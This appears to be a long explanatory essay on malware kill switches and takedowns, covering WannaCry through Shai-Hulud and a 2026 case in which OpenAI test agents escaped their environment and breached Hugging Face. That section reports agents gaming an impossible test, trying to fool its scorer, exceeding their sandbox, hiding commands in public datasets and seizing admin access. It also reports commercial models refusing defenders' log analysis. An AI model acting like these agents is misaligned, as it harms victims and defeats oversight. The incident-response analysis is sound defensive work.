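The worm spread for about six hours before Hutchins registered the domain. In England it locked 34 of the 236 NHS trusts and 595 doctors' practices out of some of their computers. Another 46 trusts reported no infection but were disrupted, often because they had shut down systems as a precaution. Five hospitals turned away some emergency patients, and NHS England estimated that about 19,000 appointments were cancelled.

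Estimates of the worldwide damage vary. Smart cites a Europol figure of more than 230,000 computers within a day. In late May, Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm had encrypted a few hundred thousand computers before the kill switch worked. In June, Neino told Congress that it may have affected between one and two million, an estimate he said he based on the speed of the attack.

The sinkhole's records measure what happened afterwards, though they count several different things:

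| Period | Recorded by the sinkhole | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | 727,000 internet addresses | Kryptos Logic |
| First month | Over 60 million attempts | Neino |
| May to December 2017 | About 900 million attempts | Kryptos Logic |
| June 2019 | About 60 million attempts | TechCrunch |

As with Conficker, the number of IP addresses the sinkhole records can differ from the number of machines. The number of attempts is even harder to interpret, because WannaCry exited without installing itself when the check succeeded, and the computer remained vulnerable. Another infected machine could then break in again, producing another request. If a network has 1,000 vulnerable computers and the worm enters each of them 100 times in a week, the sinkhole records 100,000 attempts, but without the kill switch at most 1,000 computers would have had their files encrypted.

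The number of infected machines is hard to estimate even within a single organisation. One had a single infection on 18 May and had sent nearly 150,000 requests by 25 May. Kryptos Logic guessed that these came from at least 15,000 machines and possibly as many as 150,000. Neino relied on similar guesswork to estimate that the first month's 60 million attempts could have affected at least 10 to 15 million systems.

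The 2019 figure has a further problem, because some of the 60 million attempts probably came from altered versions of WannaCry that the switch could not stop and that could not have encrypted anything anyway. Hankins described the attempts as ransomware that the switch had prevented from running. But many of the altered versions that Sophos examined kept the request to the original domain and ignored the result, so the sinkhole would still have received their requests.

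Between 15 May and mid-September, officials found 21 NHS trusts whose computers were contacting the domain but had not been locked, in addition to the 34 trusts that the worm had already locked out. Some of the 21 may have been contacting the domain as part of their own security work. If all 21 were infected, the kill switch saved at least some computers at each of them. The benefit could be larger, because each trust that escaped encryption also did less to spread the worm to others.

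Of the 34 trusts, 29 were in the north of England or in the Midlands and the east. NHS England believes these regions suffered most because the worm reached them early, before the kill switch took effect. That fits the idea that the worm would have done much more damage with a few more hours to spread, although the regions may have differed in other ways.

The switch also gave people time to install Microsoft's fix. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 3,486 doctors' practices in England had installed it. Most were closed at weekends, and NHS staff worked overtime to prevent a new wave of infections when the practices reopened on Monday.

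Kryptos Logic estimated that without the switch, the worldwide cost could have reached tens of billions of dollars. The company stood to benefit from a high figure, and nobody can know how fast other defenders would have patched or disconnected their machines. But judging by the records, the worm continued to enter hundreds of thousands of computers after the switch had stopped it from encrypting them. The switch very probably prevented more damage than WannaCry had done by that afternoon.

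With the domain registered, a computer that the worm entered showed no sign of trouble, so its owner had little reason to fix it. On 8 and 9 June the sinkhole recorded about 275,000 attempts from one hospital on the American east coast. Neino thought the hospital probably still did not know.

### How much was luck

Members of Congress congratulated Neino, and one of them, Donald Beyer, said the country had been "very lucky" that Neino's company found the switch quickly. Kryptos Logic rejected the popular story of an accidental hero, since registering such domains was Hutchins's job. Grooten argued that somebody else would have bought this one if Hutchins had not. Huss, working separately in Michigan, identified the kill switch on the same day.

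Hutchins registered the domain about four hours before he and Hankins understood the code. If they had waited until then, the worm would have spread for ten hours instead of six. That would have meant two-thirds more victims at a steady rate of infection, or 16 times as many if the number of victims had been doubling every hour. The real figure would probably have fallen between these, since a worm's growth slows as it runs out of vulnerable machines.

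Registering the domain early was risky but reasonable, because Hutchins had often registered such domains without doing harm. If WannaCry's author had reversed the check, so that a reply from the domain started the encryption, registering it would have done enormous harm.

The timing of the attack also helped limit the damage. Microsoft's fix had been available for two months, and the worm struck on a Friday, just before most doctors' practices closed.

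The greatest luck was that WannaCry contained the check and that anyone could satisfy it by buying a domain. In 2019 Microsoft fixed BlueKeep, another Windows flaw that a worm could have used, but about a million computers were still vulnerable weeks later. "We're not getting a kill switch this time," Hankins told TechCrunch, and said he had panicked when he heard about the flaw.

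## SUNBURST, Mozi and recent worms: when defenders can use the switch

WannaCry's kill switch accepted a reply from any web server, so a stranger could trigger it by buying a domain. Such a switch is unauthenticated, meaning that the program checks whether something has happened but not who caused it. An authenticated switch also checks who gave the order, usually through a cryptographic signature like the one on Conficker's updates. Few malware authors want outsiders to stop their software, so an unauthenticated switch is usually an oversight, and defenders cannot count on finding one.

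### SUNBURST: an address that ended the program

SUNBURST was a backdoor that intruders planted in updates for Orion, a network monitoring program made by SolarWinds. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that SolarWinds may have delivered the backdoor to nearly 18,000 customers and that many US federal agencies used Orion. On 13 December 2020 the security company FireEye published an analysis that traced the tampering back to March.

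Each copy of SUNBURST generated a host name and looked it up to learn which server to contact. The front part of the name varied, but the name always ended in avsvmcloud.com, so whoever controlled that domain could answer every lookup. Defenders did not have to predict and register a new set of domains every day, as they had with Conficker.

SUNBURST compared the address in the answer with a built-in list. The list contained the private addresses that organisations use inside their own networks, such as those beginning with 10, and four blocks of public addresses, according to iTnews' *FireEye, GoDaddy and Microsoft flick SolarWinds SUNBURST 'killswitch'*. If the address matched, the program shut itself down and never ran again.

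One of the public blocks, 20.140.0.0/15, belonged to Microsoft and contained the 131,072 addresses from 20.140.0.0 to 20.141.255.255. Computer Weekly reported that FireEye, Microsoft and GoDaddy, the domain's registrar, made every name under avsvmcloud.com resolve to 20.140.0.1. The next time a copy of SUNBURST looked up its server, it received an address on its list and stopped.

A KrebsOnSecurity reader who had looked at part of the code thought the private addresses were there to detect a researcher's sandbox, which was probably also the purpose of WannaCry's check. Microsoft's address block may have served a related purpose, since a DNS answer pointing there could mean that Microsoft had taken over the domain. The intruders may have wanted the program to stop in that case, which would mean they built the switch that Microsoft later used.

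The same reader thought a company could deactivate SUNBURST on its own network by answering the lookups with a private address. Another reader disagreed, but FireEye's list, printed in Security Affairs' *FireEye, GoDaddy, and Microsoft created a kill switch for SolarWinds backdoor*, supports the first reader. Unlike WannaCry's switch, this one needed no working web server, because SUNBURST's response depended only on the lookup.

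The intruders already owned the domain, so the defenders needed GoDaddy's cooperation. One reader found it "quite scary" that companies could take over a domain without a court order. Another replied that domain holders only lease their names, and that a registrar can end the lease if the holder breaks the terms. That describes GoDaddy's position fairly, but it still lets the companies decide without a judge reviewing the decision first.

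When the companies used the switch, the hackers were only suspected to be Russian, according to reports at the time. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, four months later, on 15 April 2021.

### Why the intruders stayed in

FireEye warned on 16 December that the switch would not remove the intruders from every network. In the cases it had investigated, the intruders had quickly moved from SUNBURST to other ways of getting in that did not depend on the answer from avsvmcloud.com.

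Suppose the intruders entered a company through SUNBURST in June and installed a second backdoor two days later. In December, SUNBURST receives the listed address and stops. The second backdoor keeps running because it contacts a different server and does not make the same check. The switch therefore gave most protection to organisations that had installed the tainted update but that the intruders had not yet explored, because in the others the intruders no longer needed SUNBURST.

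Control of the domain also helped defenders find the organisations that needed closer investigation. KrebsOnSecurity thought the companies involved could probably see who was still infected. RedDrip, a Chinese security team, worked out how SUNBURST disguised its communications and published a decoder that identified nearly a hundred suspected victims, including universities and governments.

### Mozi: an order that needed the author's key

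Somebody shut down most of the Mozi botnet in August 2023, and outsiders still don't know who. Mozi was a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers, digital cameras and similar devices, and it entered many of them through weak or default passwords. It had infected more than 1.5 million devices since 2019, according to The Record.

ESET, a Slovak security company, saw Mozi's activity collapse in India on 8 August and in China on 16 August. On 27 September it found a control message that had probably caused the collapse. The message, sent eight times, told infected devices to download and install an update. The update stopped and replaced the original Mozi program, switched off remote-login services and closed several ports. A later version also contacted a remote server, probably to let the sender count the devices.

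The message was signed with the correct private key, and the update had much in common with Mozi's original source code. ESET therefore suggested that the sender could have been Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate. It took the one-week gap between the shutdowns in India and China as a sign of planning.

ESET found the message seven weeks after the collapse in India and first saw the server hosting the update on 20 September, so it inferred that the same program had caused the drop in August. The inference is reasonable because the program's actions would have produced such a drop, but ESET did not report observing this happen.

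The Record reports that China arrested Mozi's creators in 2021. That makes police involvement more plausible, because the police would have had access to people who knew the key. But the botnet kept running for about two years after the arrests, so during that time the police either did not have the key or did not use it. A signature proves only that the sender had the key, not whether the sender was an author who had lost interest, an author under arrest or somebody who had stolen it.

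No outside researcher could have done the same, however well they understood Mozi, because the devices would have rejected an order without that signature. Police could have done something similar to Conficker if they had arrested its author and recovered the key.

Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* reported that only a small fraction of the bots still worked. But the replacement program kept Mozi's foothold, so an unknown person's software remained on devices whose owners had not agreed to it. Closing the remote-login services may also have locked out some owners who used them.

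### GlassWorm: instructions on a public ledger

In October 2025, Koi Security reported a campaign called GlassWorm, which spread through extensions, or add-ons for code editors. Most of the infected extensions were on Open VSX, a public registry. The attacker had written the malicious code in characters that code editors display as blank space. GlassWorm stole cryptocurrency and gave the attacker remote access to the machine. It also stole access tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password, and the attacker used them to infect more extensions.

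Koi called GlassWorm a worm and described the cycle as automatic. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, disputed this in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). It wrote that the malware stole credentials that could extend the attacker's reach but did not spread between machines by itself. Under the strict definition, GlassWorm is a worm only if a program, rather than a person, used the stolen tokens.

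GlassWorm's most unusual feature was the way it found its control server. Solana, a cryptocurrency network, records transactions in a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers hold copies of. A transaction can include a short text called a memo, and GlassWorm's author used memos like notes on a public noticeboard:

1. The author posts a transaction linked to a particular wallet, or account, with the location of the current server in its memo.
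2. Infected machines know the wallet. They look up its recent transactions through a public Solana service and read the memo.
3. They contact that server and download the next program.
4. If defenders shut the server down, the author posts a new memo for a fraction of a cent, and the machines move to the new location.

Nobody can change a Solana memo the way a registry can change where a domain points. Blocking Solana's public services for everyone would also cut off legitimate users, but a company that doesn't need Solana can block those services on its own network.

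However, the memo only gave the infected machines the address of a server. That server was rented, so its hosting company could switch it off, and the registry that carried the infected extensions could delete them. GlassWorm also kept a backup address in the title of a Google Calendar event, which Google could remove.

The Eclipse Foundation deleted the extensions it knew about, revoked the stolen tokens and declared the incident closed on 21 October. On 6 November, Koi Security found three more infected extensions. The author had posted a new memo, but the machines it directed were still using servers that Koi had publicly identified the month before. The blockchain let the author replace those servers, but the author had not needed to because nobody had shut them down.

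Koi estimated that there were about 10,000 new infections, roughly the number of times the three extensions had been downloaded. Download counts are an uncertain measure of infections. The Eclipse Foundation thought October's figure of 35,800 was too high because it included downloads by bots and downloads the attacker generated to make the extensions look popular.

The attacker had also left part of a server exposed, and Koi copied data from it. The data included a partial list of victims, among them a government body in the Middle East, and a record of the attacker's own keystrokes. Koi concluded that the attacker spoke Russian, and it gave police the attacker's account names on several cryptocurrency exchanges, leads that the code alone did not provide.

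### Cutting four channels at once

By 2026 GlassWorm could also fetch settings through a fourth channel, BitTorrent's distributed hash table, which is a directory that file-sharing programs spread across their users' computers. At 14:00 UTC on 26 May the security company CrowdStrike, working with Google and Shadowserver, disrupted the blockchain, BitTorrent, calendar and direct-server channels at the same time. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* explains that the operators could have used any surviving channel to rebuild the others.

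How CrowdStrike dealt with the blockchain is unclear. *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* reports that CrowdStrike told iTnews of a "takeover" of several Solana wallets, but iTnews could not establish what this involved or whether CrowdStrike had obtained the wallets' private keys. Although nobody can edit an old memo, anyone with a wallet's key can post a new one. If CrowdStrike had the keys, it could have posted a memo that sent the machines to its own server, which is the method the malware's author used to direct them.

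CrowdStrike also declined to explain its action on the BitTorrent channel. iTnews thought it looked like an eclipse attack, in which defenders surround a machine on a peer-to-peer network with peers they control, so that it receives messages only from them.

CrowdStrike says all infected machines now contact a sinkhole address that the company operates. Organisations can find infections by searching their network records for that address.

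CrowdStrike did not name the operators but thought they were probably in Russia. The malware exited if a computer's language, region and time-zone settings matched Russia or certain other former Soviet states, and its code contained comments in Russian. CrowdStrike acknowledged that others can copy such checks and that an AI tool might have written the comments. The exit is a kind of kill switch, but it works on only one computer at a time, and only if the owner is willing to change those settings.

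In CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on open-source supply chain*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that disruption is one of the best tools when operators live where police cannot reach them. He said it would raise their costs but did not claim it would eliminate them. CrowdStrike also welcomed the chance to act without years of court proceedings. It did not give a legal basis for taking over the wallets, a question that prosecutors in the Coreflood case had put to a judge.

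A probable successor appeared two weeks later. *GlassWASM* (Edwards, 2026) describes two infected extensions uploaded to Open VSX on 9 and 10 June. They read Solana memos in the same format as GlassWorm's, and Edwards linked them to GlassWorm's developer with medium confidence. The first memo in the new wallet dated from 23 May, three days before the takedown. If Edwards is right about the link, the operators had prepared another channel before they lost the old ones.

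Open VSX removed both extensions soon after Edwards's company, Socket, reported them. The memo was still on the ledger, but the server it named was not sending infected machines any more malware when Edwards checked.

### Shai-Hulud's second wave: files as hostages

A successful takedown of the second wave of a worm called Shai-Hulud could have destroyed the victims' files, whereas in the cases so far, a failed takedown left the malware running.

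Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for packages of reusable JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole the developer's tokens, added itself to as many as 100 of their own packages and published them. The first wave came in September 2025. The second, on 24 November, infected 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025).

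It needed no control server to spread, because each copy carried everything required to make the next. It also stored what it stole in public repositories, or project folders, on GitHub, where many developers keep their code. Every repository had the same description, so researchers could search for that description and count victims. Datadog found more than 14,000 of these repositories under more than 500 accounts, and considered this a minimum.

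The worm also searched for the repositories by their shared description when it found no working GitHub token on a computer, so that it could use a token stolen from someone else. If that failed too and the computer had no npm token, the worm tried to delete everything in the user's home folder and overwrite the data so that the owner could not recover it.

GitLab (2025), a rival of GitHub, called this a dead man's switch in an early analysis. It warned that if GitHub deleted the worm's repositories in bulk, or npm cancelled the stolen tokens, thousands of computers might destroy their users' files at the same time. GitLab believed the worm's author was using this threat to protect the worm from a takedown.

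The analysts described the trigger differently. GitLab wrote that the worm continuously monitored its access to GitHub and npm. Datadog called the deletion a last resort if the worm could neither spread nor send out data. Koi Security, as reported by The Hacker News (2025), said the deletion happened if the worm could not log in or secure a lasting place on the computer.

The difference affects how many people a takedown would hurt. Every infected computer is at risk when GitHub acts if the worm checks continuously, but mainly those that run it afterwards if it checks only when it runs. The code that GitLab and Datadog published contains a single check and no loop to repeat it, which fits Datadog's account better. But both firms had to reconstruct the code from a disguised original, and a defender deciding on 24 November could not safely have assumed that the worm checks only when it runs.

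The printed code also suggests that some measures were safer than others. When npm refused an upload, the worm only logged an error, so npm could stop it from spreading without setting off the deletion. Datadog saw no newly infected packages after 6 p.m. UTC that day and thought npm might have taken such measures. Removing the GitHub repositories was riskier, because they held the borrowed tokens that kept the worm from starting the deletion.

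Defenders could in principle have exploited the way the worm borrowed tokens. It accepted any working token it found under the shared description, without checking who had put it there. GitHub could have created a sinkhole on its own platform by planting a token for an account it controlled. The worm would then have sent its stolen data to that account instead of deleting files. GitHub would also have received people's passwords this way. Neither GitLab nor Datadog reports that anyone tried it.

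### What defenders have to ask first

Cancelling a stolen token is as routine as registering an unclaimed control domain, but Shai-Hulud's author set the worm to do damage in response. Defenders who act before checking for such a trigger can now cause the damage themselves.

Those questions are still about the code. GitLab published its warning the day researchers identified the second wave, without knowing who was behind it. The security company Wiz, quoted by The Hacker News, thought different people might be behind the two waves.

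Delay is also risky. While a stolen token remains valid, the thief can use it to read private code, and the worm can use an npm token to infect more packages. To reduce both risks, defenders can start with steps that do not touch infected computers, such as refusing new uploads and removing infected packages. They can then cancel the tokens, but only after checking what the worm does when it loses them.

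### Mini Shai-Hulud: a threat addressed to defenders

A worm called Mini Shai-Hulud made the penalty explicit in May 2026. Within six minutes on 11 May, it published 84 infected versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. Two days later the total was 403 versions of 172 packages, according to figures quoted by VentureBeat. Akamai attributed the campaign to TeamPCP, a group name that does not identify anyone.

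The infected packages passed the usual security checks. TanStack's releases came from an automated system that proved its identity to npm and signed what it published. The attackers took over this release process, so the infected versions had genuine signatures. Such a signature shows which system published a package, but not whether someone tampered with that system.

*When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, the software company Infinum's account of its own response, describes how the worm then installed a small program on a developer's computer. The program checked once a minute, for 24 hours, whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If somebody had cancelled it, the program deleted the user's home folder. If the developer did not belong to an organisation on GitHub, the worm also published the stolen data with a warning that cancelling the token would wipe the owner's computer.

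That message makes the author's purpose clearer than it was in November. A threat can deter defenders only if they know about it, and the earlier worm contained no warning of its threat.

| | Second wave, November 2025 | Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the worm checks | Whether it has any usable GitHub token or an npm token | Whether one stolen GitHub token still works |
| When it checks | Continuously, according to GitLab; the printed code shows one check per run | Every minute for 24 hours |
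| What could trigger deletion | Deleting the worm's repositories, cancelling tokens, or perhaps disconnecting the computer | Cancelling the token |

The last row matters to anyone with an infected computer, because a first step that is safe for one worm may not be safe for another with a similar name and methods. For Mini Shai-Hulud, VentureBeat reported that Wiz advised isolating the machine before cancelling the token. By GitLab's account of the November worm, disconnecting a computer could have triggered the deletion, because the worm would have lost access to GitHub and npm at the same time.

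Mini Shai-Hulud also had a protected way to recover from a takedown. If defenders seized the domain that received its stolen data, it searched GitHub for a marked message containing a new domain. It accepted only messages with a valid signature, so defenders could not use a fake one. GitHub could still remove the real messages, whereas nobody can remove a memo on Solana.

Infinum told all its engineers not to cancel tokens or stop suspicious programs. It then used its device-management system to search every computer for traces of the worm without disturbing it. If a search had found any, the staff would have isolated the computer, copied its contents for investigation and only then replaced the passwords and tokens. They found no infected machines, so they did not test the plan on a real infection.

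The company also considered making its build systems reject any package less than 24 hours old. It thought this would have blocked most of the infected versions, since others usually found and removed them within 12 to 36 hours. Versions that took more than 24 hours to remove could still have got through.

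## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: AI agents contained before they were identified

Infinum knew what to look for on its computers because others had already analyzed Mini Shai-Hulud's code. Hugging Face, whose platform stores AI models and datasets, had no fixed code to study when AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. These agents are programs in which an AI model chooses an action, sees the result and then chooses the next one. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and learned a week later that they belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

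OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software by using a particular flaw, and had turned off some of the safeguards its public products have. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face without orders from anyone at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found from the agents' transcripts and messages that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three researchers, who work for the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research, estimate that about 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

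Many of the test's tasks were impossible, and the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving them. They believed that an automated scorer would also check their method, so they looked for a way to fool it. Hugging Face later inferred that they had come to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they came mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

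### The attack and the response

Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines that run its live service. At 16:07 UTC, an agent ran its own commands on such a server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which the company says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

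Hugging Face credits its discovery of the intrusion to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools raised alerts during the attack but nobody connected them in time. The company has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach staff within minutes, on any day of the week.

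The table sets Hugging Face's actions beside what the two companies knew about the culprit.

| Date | What Hugging Face did | What the companies knew about the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Found the intrusion and, on the 13th, cut the agents off | Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were; OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone |
| By 16 July | Closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked stolen credentials, told the police and published a disclosure | The attacker was a system of AI agents, running on an unknown model |
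| 17 July | Heard from OpenAI, which asked as a customer whether its own data was affected | Neither company saw a connection |
| 19 July | – | OpenAI traced odd activity in its own systems to its tests, but did not link it to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Compared evidence with OpenAI | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI said so publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the model behind the attack as "still not known", but by then the company had finished the most urgent repairs. For these repairs, it needed to know which flaws the agents had used, which machines they had entered and which passwords and keys they had taken, all of which it could find in its own systems. It also owned the affected machines, so, unlike the Conficker Working Group, it could rebuild them within days without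 asking anyone.

One measure did need outside help. The agents were working from a program they had taken over, which a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face contacted Modal to get them locked out. Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from the program, which recorded the attack in far more detail than a sinkhole could have. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, reported that Modal's chief technology officer had confirmed that an account there was compromised. Modal says the agents did not get into its own platform. Like GoDaddy in the SUNBURST case, Modal could act on evidence of abuse without knowing who was behind it.

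### How much the lockout achieved

The attack had already lost most of its strength when Hugging Face cut the agents off. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at once. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators think something outside the agents ended their runs, but they do not know what. The remaining agents had also become less interested because they had found nothing at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

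Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, including their preparations elsewhere. The daily number fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th, according to noze's figures.

The remaining agents could still do harm. Late on 12 July they joined Hugging Face's private network, and within two hours they had downloaded private source code. The lockout on 13 July ended their access. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents detected that their stolen keys no longer worked. One concluded that a server was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover, while another told the others that a token was now invalid. The last action that Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 UTC that day.

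OpenAI also told the investigators that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July, although its agents kept running for another six days. The repairs therefore seem to have held, but only against a reduced group of agents that had mostly stopped targeting Hugging Face. Nobody knows whether they would have held against all 700 agents at the height of the attack.

### A command channel with no domain to register

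The agents controlled Hugging Face's servers through Hugging Face's own website and other online services, without setting up a server of their own. They installed a script on the servers that checked a public dataset on the website every five seconds, ran any new commands it found and uploaded the results to the same dataset. According to noze, the channel also included text-sharing sites, file hosts and more than a hundred single-use addresses on a service that records web requests.

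The servers acted as a botnet's infected machines do, and the agents acted as its controller. But the agents had no domain that a registry could take away, because every domain name in the channel belonged to a legitimate service. Blocking huggingface.co would have shut down the victim's business, and a security tool that judges domains by their reputation would not have flagged it.

Hugging Face was both the victim and one of the hosts, so it could delete the agents' datasets and close the accounts they used without asking a registry or a court. In GlassWorm's case, only Google could remove the calendar entry. Hugging Face could perhaps also have placed a stop command in the dataset, as US officials did through Coreflood's servers, if the script did not check for a signature. It had little reason to try, since it could rebuild the machines.

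A channel on public services also leaves evidence where outsiders can find it. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, examined what the agents had left in public repositories. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traced several accounts and concluded that the agents probably used them to send commands and collect results. It also reported signs that the agents had written to datasets belonging to an official Hugging Face account.

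Much of this material was encrypted, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face later uncovered by reproducing the agents' key. A company that knows which passwords were stolen can revoke those, but otherwise it has to replace every password. Hugging Face revoked some that it knew were stolen and replaced others as a precaution.

Even a perfect sinkhole would only have cut the agents off from the servers they had taken over. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so they could still have looked for another way in or another target.

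### AI models that refused to help

To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It first gave the logs to leading AI models that their developers offer online. The models' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. noze, summarising Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

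Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The agents met no such obstacle, because OpenAI had switched off the relevant safeguards for its test. On 16 July Hugging Face guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong, but Hugging Face's advice to other defenders did not depend on them. It recommended choosing a capable model before an attack and having it ready to run in-house, and added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

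Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts at OpenAI's offices. The model's cybersecurity safeguards interfered with the work until OpenAI gave the team access without them. OpenAI could do this safely because it knew who they were. A provider contacted by a stranger during an attack has to decide whether to trust them, as does a registry asked to block a long list of domains. Providers could approve defenders in advance, but many companies would probably not think to apply until they were attacked.

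### How the two companies found the match

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on an internal server that supplied software to its research systems. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, three pieces of evidence made the connection the next day:

- **Revoked credentials.** The agents had stored files in an account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Among those files, OpenAI's staff found credentials for Hugging Face, and they contacted the company about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them during its response to the intrusion.
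- **A hostname.** Hugging Face had come across the name of OpenAI's internal software server in its own investigation.
- **A shared account.** Hugging Face had also come across the same Organization 1 account.

The credentials alone could have been a coincidence, since two attackers can steal the same key and Hugging Face was also replacing keys as a precaution. The account was better evidence, but somebody had leaked its login details on the public internet, so others could have used it. The hostname was stronger evidence still, because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI that an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use, and the three together left little doubt.

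Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) compiles a chronology from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. His favourite detail was that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

OpenAI attributed the intrusion about a day after its alert, whereas the US government took seven months to attribute WannaCry formally. OpenAI was faster because it could examine its own systems and was willing to report what it found. Most attackers will not cooperate in this way, and without OpenAI's report, Hugging Face might have searched for much longer.

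OpenAI had asked Hugging Face about OpenAI's data on 17 July, two days before the alert. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname and mentioned it then, OpenAI could have recognised its server that day, but OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the name. A victim that cannot identify an attacker can still share the machine names and accounts it has found, in case somebody recognises them.

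### The source was still running

More than six days passed between the last recorded action against Hugging Face and 17:37 UTC on 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs. In that time the agents went further into OpenAI's own research systems. They were still gaining access on the afternoon of the 19th, after the alert:

| Time (UTC), 19 July | Event inside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
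| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the software server |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |

Some of the agents active that day ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They found a stolen signing key and other material that earlier agents had left on the software server, and used them to make themselves administrators. Ending the earlier agents' runs had not been enough, because later agents could still use what those agents had left behind.

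OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the tests. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On 5 July staff found that somebody had gained administrator access to the software server. They took it offline and fixed the known vulnerabilities, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has admitted that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

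On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew whose agents they were dealing with. That made it possible to stop the agents, but someone still had to decide to do so, and the staff did not see how serious the behaviour was.

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it shut things down in stages:

- **19–20 July:** It stopped the running ExploitGym tests and blocked new ones. It removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and cut off its research systems' outbound network access.
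- **23 July:** It reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family, and it locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- **25 July:** It stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
- **29 July:** It shut down one more version from the same family, which it had overlooked.

Hugging Face could have done none of this, however well it understood the attack. It could block access to its own systems, but only the owner of the agents could switch them off. Even OpenAI took nine days after making the match to find the last version, although its own staff had put every copy there. AI that copies itself onto other people's computers would be harder to track down.

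OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff do not have to understand an alert before acting on it. If its monitors report a severe problem with a model's behaviour and on-call staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that judgement in hindsight, after using what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour. A warning would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they had failed to do in June.

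### Who answers for it

By 16 July Hugging Face had gone to the police, though it had no suspect. After OpenAI came forward, Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet and led to its author's conviction. One of his readers replied that prosecutors had been able to prove intent in that case, while OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states asked it to preserve its documents.

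Schneier also wrote that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. The public could not rule out that such a model was responsible during the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement.

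## Self-replicating AI: what defenders could seize

OpenAI could switch off its agents in July 2026 because they ran on its own computers. That year, three research groups tested how close existing models were to copying themselves onto other people's computers.

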